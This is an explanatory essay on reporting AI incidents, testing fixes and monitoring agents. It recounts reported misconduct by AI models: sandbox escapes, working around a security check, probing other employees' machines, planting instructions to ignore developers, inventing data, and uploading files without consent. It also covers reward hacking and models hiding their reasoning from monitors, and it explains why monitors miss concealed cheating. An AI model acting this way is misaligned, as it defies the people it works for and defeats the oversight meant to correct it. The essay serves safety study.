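OpenAI now publishes some incidents that no law clearly obliges it to report. It released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and the first six reports on September 16, 2026. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) explains that any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then put on one of three tracks. OpenAI publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Larger investigations, mostly complex cases that involve other organisations, take longer, though the company may issue a first notice before finishing. Employees who want to disclose a case and are overruled can appeal to senior leadership, an option that GPT-4o's testers could have used.

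Each of the six reports describes a particular behaviour, which makes them much more like the detailed refund alert than "quality score down 2%". In one, an unreleased model wrote instructions into the summaries of its own conversations, including directions to ignore messages from developers, and OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries. In another, a model that couldn't retrieve some earnings data looked for exposed access keys in public code, tried to use disposable email addresses, and then made the data up. In a third, models trying to get citations or image-search results uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user.

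That level of detail lets other developers act on the reports. A company that reads about the uploads can immediately search its own agents' records for the same kind of hosting service. Several of the reported incidents also began the same way, with the model lacking a file, tool or piece of data it needed and looking for a way around the obstacle. Engineers elsewhere could test their own models for this behavior without access to OpenAI's.

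OpenAI says it observed the six cases in the last six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October, eleven months before publication. If both are right, OpenAI took at least five months to notice that incident. The six- and twelve-day limits apply only after somebody has flagged a case, so they don't address slow detection. OpenAI also chose the cases itself. It says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators. Until those exist, the number of reports a company publishes reflects its openness at least as much as its models' behaviour.

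### When the model belongs to another company

Most companies that deploy AI rent the model from a provider, so neither side can see the whole of a failure. The deploying company knows its prompts, its tools and what the customer wanted. The provider knows when it changed the weights or the server software, and which server handled a request. Whichever side receives an alert often needs information from the other to diagnose it.

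If the shop's engineer had restored the old prompt and the false refund messages had continued, a useful report to the provider would contain the identifiers and exact times of some failing requests, the model version, and a short input that reproduces the fault, with the customers' details removed. It would also give the results of repeating that input, such as "14 failures in 20 runs today, 2 in 20 with the same input last month", because a message saying only that "the model has got worse" would be one of many similar complaints. The provider can use the request identifiers to check whether the failures share a server pool or a software version, which the shop cannot find out.

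Providers also have to inform their customers. Anthropic's 2025 routing error affected very different shares of traffic on different platforms, so a provider's notice should give the dates and the affected share for each model and platform. Preferably, it should also list the customer's own affected requests, so that the customer can tell which of its users to contact. The provider usually can't contact those users itself, because it doesn't know who they are.

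Providers see some misbehaviour before their customers do, as with OpenAI's monitoring of customers' agents. Often only the customer can tell whether a flagged action was actually misbehaviour, since an agent that deletes a folder may have had permission in an email the provider never saw.

The two companies should settle in their contract who contacts whom, how quickly, and who may switch off what. Nelson and colleagues give similar advice for any incident response that depends on outside suppliers. EU law will require an organisation that uses a high-risk system and identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the authorities. A shop can also request a fixed model version where the provider offers one. It can then go back to the previous version without waiting for the provider, and ask for an explanation later.

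## Checking that a fix worked and keeping the monitor honest

The online shop stopped its false refund messages by restoring the old German prompt. It had written the new prompt for a reason, so it will want to release a corrected version. First, it needs a test that the faulty prompt fails and the corrected one passes.

### Turning an incident into a test

The engineer can start from one of the saved conversations, say one with 24 messages about a late parcel, a change of address and finally a refund. The engineer deletes one part, such as the messages about the address, and reruns the rest with the faulty prompt. If the assistant still announces the refund too early, the engineer leaves that part out. If not, the engineer puts it back and tries deleting another. This is ablation again, applied to the conversation instead of the prompt. The remaining conversation might be one German message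 asking for a refund and a tool result that reads "pending approval".

Each deletion needs several runs, as the earlier reruns did. If the conversation normally fails 70% of the time and the deletion has no effect, the chance of five clean runs in a row is only about 0.2%.

The short case is quick to run and shows which parts of the conversation matter. But the assistant may fail it for a different reason, for instance by inventing a refund because the order details are gone, so the judge's answers and quotations should match those from the original. Shortening can also remove a condition that nobody knew was important. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test without the pause would have missed it. The shop should keep the full conversation as a second, slower test.

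A fix can easily fit one wording and nothing else, so the team also writes variants:

| Variant | Faulty repair that it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Customer writes in dialect or with spelling mistakes | A rule that depends on one phrasing |
| Tool returns "in review" | A rule that names only "pending approval" |
| Customer cancels an order instead of returning it | A rule that covers only returns |
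| Tool returns "completed" | An assistant that no longer confirms any refund |

The last row is easy to forget. An assistant that never confirmed a refund would pass all the others.

Someone other than the person repairing the prompt should write some of the variants and keep them hidden. If the new prompt passes 99% of the visible variants but only 80% of the hidden ones, its writer has fitted it to the test. Retraining can also fit a model to a test. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. It also explained how one test, a "honeypot" that tempts the model to misbehave, related to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. Readers need this information because a model that passes a test resembling its training may have learned little about how to behave in other situations.

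The team first runs the finished test on the faulty version. If that version passes, the test doesn't detect the failure, so a pass by the new version wouldn't show that the fix worked. The team should then run the test before every release, since a later change can bring an old fault back. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes regression tests of this kind, which check the new model against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) from earlier rounds of testing.

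These tests cover only failures that somebody has already seen. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly describes fixed evaluations as a measure of known risks and presents them alongside monitoring and adversarial auditing.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a failure occurs in 1% of the relevant conversations, and the team wants to show that its fix has brought the rate below 0.1%. By the rule of three, it needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. Three hundred clean trials would show only that the rate is now below 1%.

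A good fix can still fail this test. If it has really lowered the rate to 0.02%, five times better than the target, 3,000 trials will include at least one failure about 45% of the time. The team can allow for this by planning a longer test that tolerates a few failures:

| Failures allowed | Trials needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a fix with a true rate of 0.02% passes |
|---|---|---|
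| 0 | about 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | about 7,750 | 93% |

The team has to choose a row before the test starts. If it plans for 3,000 trials, sees a failure and then extends the test to 4,740, it gives a bad fix a second chance to pass.

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% will wrongly report about three failures in 3,000 clean trials, so a person has to read every trial it flags. If its recall is 90%, it misses a tenth of the real failures, and finding none in 3,000 trials supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.11% instead of 0.1%. The trials should also cover many variants, because 3,000 runs of one conversation show only that the team has fixed that conversation.

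A test that triggers the failure more often needs fewer runs. If the faulty prompt fails the short refund case 70% of the time, about 43 clean runs are enough to show that the rate is now below 7%, a tenfold improvement. If the fix helps as much in ordinary traffic, it would bring a 1% failure rate down to 0.1%. That is a big assumption, since a fix may work well on the obvious cases and badly on the subtle ones that make up most live failures.

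The shop can check this against the live rate. Half an hour without a flag was enough to check the rollback, because the original failure was so common. To show that the rate in this slice is below 0.1%, the shop would need about 56 hours of traffic without a flag, or seven eight-hour days, at the incident's rate of 53 German refund conversations an hour. It should count the refund conversations as well as the flags, because flags would also decline if fewer people asked for refunds. It should also keep planting known failures, because a broken detector produces no flags.

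### OpenAI's long-running model

In 2026, OpenAI went through much of this sequence with a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, and OpenAI was using it internally on a limited scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, July 20, 2026) describes unwanted behaviour that the existing evaluations had missed.

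When earlier models met a restriction, they usually stopped and returned to the user. This one often kept trying, and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox. In one test, it worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its instructions were to post the result only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions were to submit it publicly on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions and spent an hour getting past the restrictions that kept it from GitHub. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

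In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been asked to solve. A security check blocked the first attempt, and the model worked around the check. It stated this aim openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. OpenAI argues that each step in a long run can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A control that approves or blocks single actions can therefore miss the problem even if it judges every action correctly.

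OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into adversarial evaluations. It reports that improvement on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in actual use. Every test built from an incident relies on this connection, but companies rarely report checking it.

The company had found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so it also trained this model to remember them, and the model remained aligned for longer. It built a monitor that follows the whole run as it develops and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. The company also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

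To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model looked around on other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Because a severity rating can depend this much on luck, a team that wants to know what its safeguards will let through next time should also rate what would have happened if the action had succeeded.

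OpenAI then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately conservative, and the company was still tuning it to interrupt legitimate work less often.

The replay is weaker evidence than it may seem. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set or the share of actions caught, and it notes that a replayed run may not repeat the original misconduct, because of randomness and because engineers can't rebuild the environment perfectly. Suppose a team replays ten situations, the model misbehaves again in six, and the monitor catches five of those. The monitor's recall is five out of six, or 83%. The other four runs don't count toward recall because the monitor had nothing to catch, and including them would raise the figure to 90%. With only six cases of misbehavior, the true recall could plausibly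 be anywhere from 36% to nearly 100%. Running each situation many times would reduce the effect of randomness, but the test would still use situations that the safeguards' designers had already studied.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and for its candour, but objected that the new safeguards mostly catch attempts without removing the motive. He doubts that the model had simply forgotten its restrictions, and thinks it was putting the goal ahead of them. That seems right for the second case, where the model wrote that it was working around a check and so had evidently not forgotten it. Better memory may still have prevented other cases. Comparing how often the model attempted such actions before and after the changes, including attempts the monitor missed, would help settle the question, but OpenAI doesn't report those figures.

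Mowshowitz also notes that people noticed some of these escapes because the model reported what it had done. If it had escaped for other reasons and kept quiet, people might never have found out, in which case no test would exist for that behaviour. A company that patches one incident after another could end up with a model that hides its misbehaviour. As a remedy, Mowshowitz tentatively suggests abandoning the training run and starting again, but concedes that this currently looks like an unreasonably high bar.

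### What a model learns from its monitor

Lowering the model's reward whenever the monitor flags its behavior is an unreliable way to remove the motive, because the model gets the same reward whether it behaved well or the monitor failed to detect what it did.

Suppose a model learns from programming tasks, earning 1 if its code passes the tests and 0 if it doesn't. It can do the work or cheat, and if it cheats, it may or may not write down its plan. A monitor reads the reasoning, and any objection sets the reward to zero. The figures are invented:

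| What the model does | Passes the tests | Monitor objects | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the work | 40% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 90% | 80% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| Cheats without writing it down | 90% | 20% | 0.90 | 0.72 |

With the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open cheating, so training may at first push the model towards honesty. But silent cheating earns the most reward, so if the model ever tries it, further training will reinforce it. If a model went from cheating openly in every run to cheating silently in every run, the share of runs the monitor flags would fall from 80% to 20%, which would look like a successful fix on a dashboard.

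Honest work is the model's best strategy only if the monitor catches more than 56% of silent cheating. On a harder task, where honest work succeeds 5% of the time, the monitor would have to catch more than 94%. The danger is therefore greatest on the tasks that are hardest for the model, where cheating also has the largest advantage over honest work.

OpenAI reported this effect in March 2025. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* describes experiments in which a language model detected cheating by reading another model's chain of thought. When the researchers penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, and the monitored model hid its intent. A company that penalises these thoughts therefore keeps most of the misbehaviour and damages one of its best ways of detecting it.

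Later work suggests that some models can hide their reasoning even without such training. In *Can Reasoning Models Obfuscate Reasoning?*, Zolkowski, Xing and colleagues (2025) found that some models completed harmful tasks undetected under strong pressure from prompts. These models concealed less in their internal reasoning than in reasoning they wrote as part of an answer.

A fall in flags can be hard to interpret. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more severe misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. If the monitor's recall had dropped from 80% to 40%, the flags would have halved without any change in behaviour. OpenAI has other evidence of improvement, including tests in realistic browsing and office settings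 in which Astra took significantly fewer destructive actions, so at least part of the fall probably reflects better behaviour, though we can't tell how much from the flags.

### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI's stated policy is to keep monitors' verdicts out of the rewards for individual runs. In its October 2026 account of its monitoring layers, OpenAI treats this as a way to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide their behavior or evade the monitors. The policy is easy to break by accident, because a large training system contains many graders (language models that score runs), and engineers can easily give one of them more of the transcript than they intended.

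In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some graders had seen the chains of thought of models in training, as Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* explains. OpenAI discovered the error when it built software to detect this kind of mistake and ran it on past training runs. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, exposing the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

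OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores the graders gave, and the models' scores on a monitorability test stayed roughly constant throughout the affected training. The company also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that test, but it did not retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed, and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the added concern about deploying these models. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for either measurement to detect. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the runs. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those runs, and the grader scored each of them lower for it, that would be 15 runs in every million. The grader's average scores would barely change, and the general test of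 monitorability might not change at all, yet the model could learn to stop mentioning the goal.

The reviewer estimates a 3% chance, roughly, that the error suppressed such mentions. If it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, but the company would have lost early evidence that something was wrong with the model's goals.

Whether 15 runs in a million are enough to teach a model anything depends on the size of the training run, which OpenAI keeps secret for commercial reasons. OpenAI also ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning, and the properties it measured changed little. Nearly all of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties but notes that others, such as rare mentions of a bad goal, may be more sensitive.

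Preventing such accidents doesn't fully protect the reasoning. Rewards for a model's final answers can also change how it reasons, an effect researchers call spillover. Companies also train new models partly on the output of old ones, which can pass on any habits of concealment. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that these two effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading.

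### Learning from incidents without teaching concealment

A company that kept incidents out of training altogether would leave its model's known tendency to break out of sandboxes uncorrected and rely on catching every attempt. The long-running model's memory training is a middle way. OpenAI learned from the incidents what the model was bad at and trained that skill directly, which does not require a monitor's verdict on each run.

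Engineers can also fix the flaw that rewarded the misbehaviour. If a model cheats because a programming task has a loophole in its tests, closing the loophole removes the reward for both open and silent cheating. In the example above, the reward for each would fall from 0.90 to whatever the cheat still earns, and honest work would earn the most without any penalty. This works only for loopholes that someone has found, which is a good reason to use the monitor to look for them.

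The team should keep some incidents and at least one monitor out of training to test fixes independently. If flags from the monitor that influenced training fall by 80% and flags from the independent one fall by 10%, the model has probably learned to avoid triggering the first monitor. Choosing between finished models can have a similar effect, because a team that trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest flags may have picked the one whose failures the monitor is most likely to miss. One choice out of 20 has a far weaker effect than a penalty applied over millions of runs, but a team that repeats it for every release should expect the monitor to become gradually less informative.

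Penalties might still work under the right conditions. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, start from a standard result in the economics of crime. If a violation brings a gain g, an inspector audits a share q of cases, and the penalty is S, then the violation doesn't pay when

q × S > g

With a gain of 1 and audits of 1% of runs, any penalty above 100 is enough to deter the agent. Courts can't always impose penalties that large, because people have limited wealth, but an AI developer writes the agent's training objective and can set the penalty as high as it likes. Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance which runs will be audited.

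If the agent can erase the evidence, raising the penalty S doesn't deter it, because the audit finds no violation and the expected penalty is zero. The only remaining deterrent is the effort of concealment, say 0.2, which is well below the gain of 1 from breaking the rule. The developer then has to make concealment harder, for example by storing the logs where the agent can't reach them, or make the violation less attractive. If the agent earns a credit of 0.9 for stopping and reporting an obstacle, breaking the rule gains it only 0.1 more, which is less than the 0.2 effort of hiding the violation.

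This theory assumes agents that understand the rules and weigh their options. Training pushes a model towards whatever happened to earn more reward, so the conditions may not be enough in practice, but they describe a real failure fairly well. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents in the Hugging Face incident already had the answers they needed, by unauthorised means. They kept attacking because the benchmark's published description led them to expect a check on how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's internal grader made no such check.
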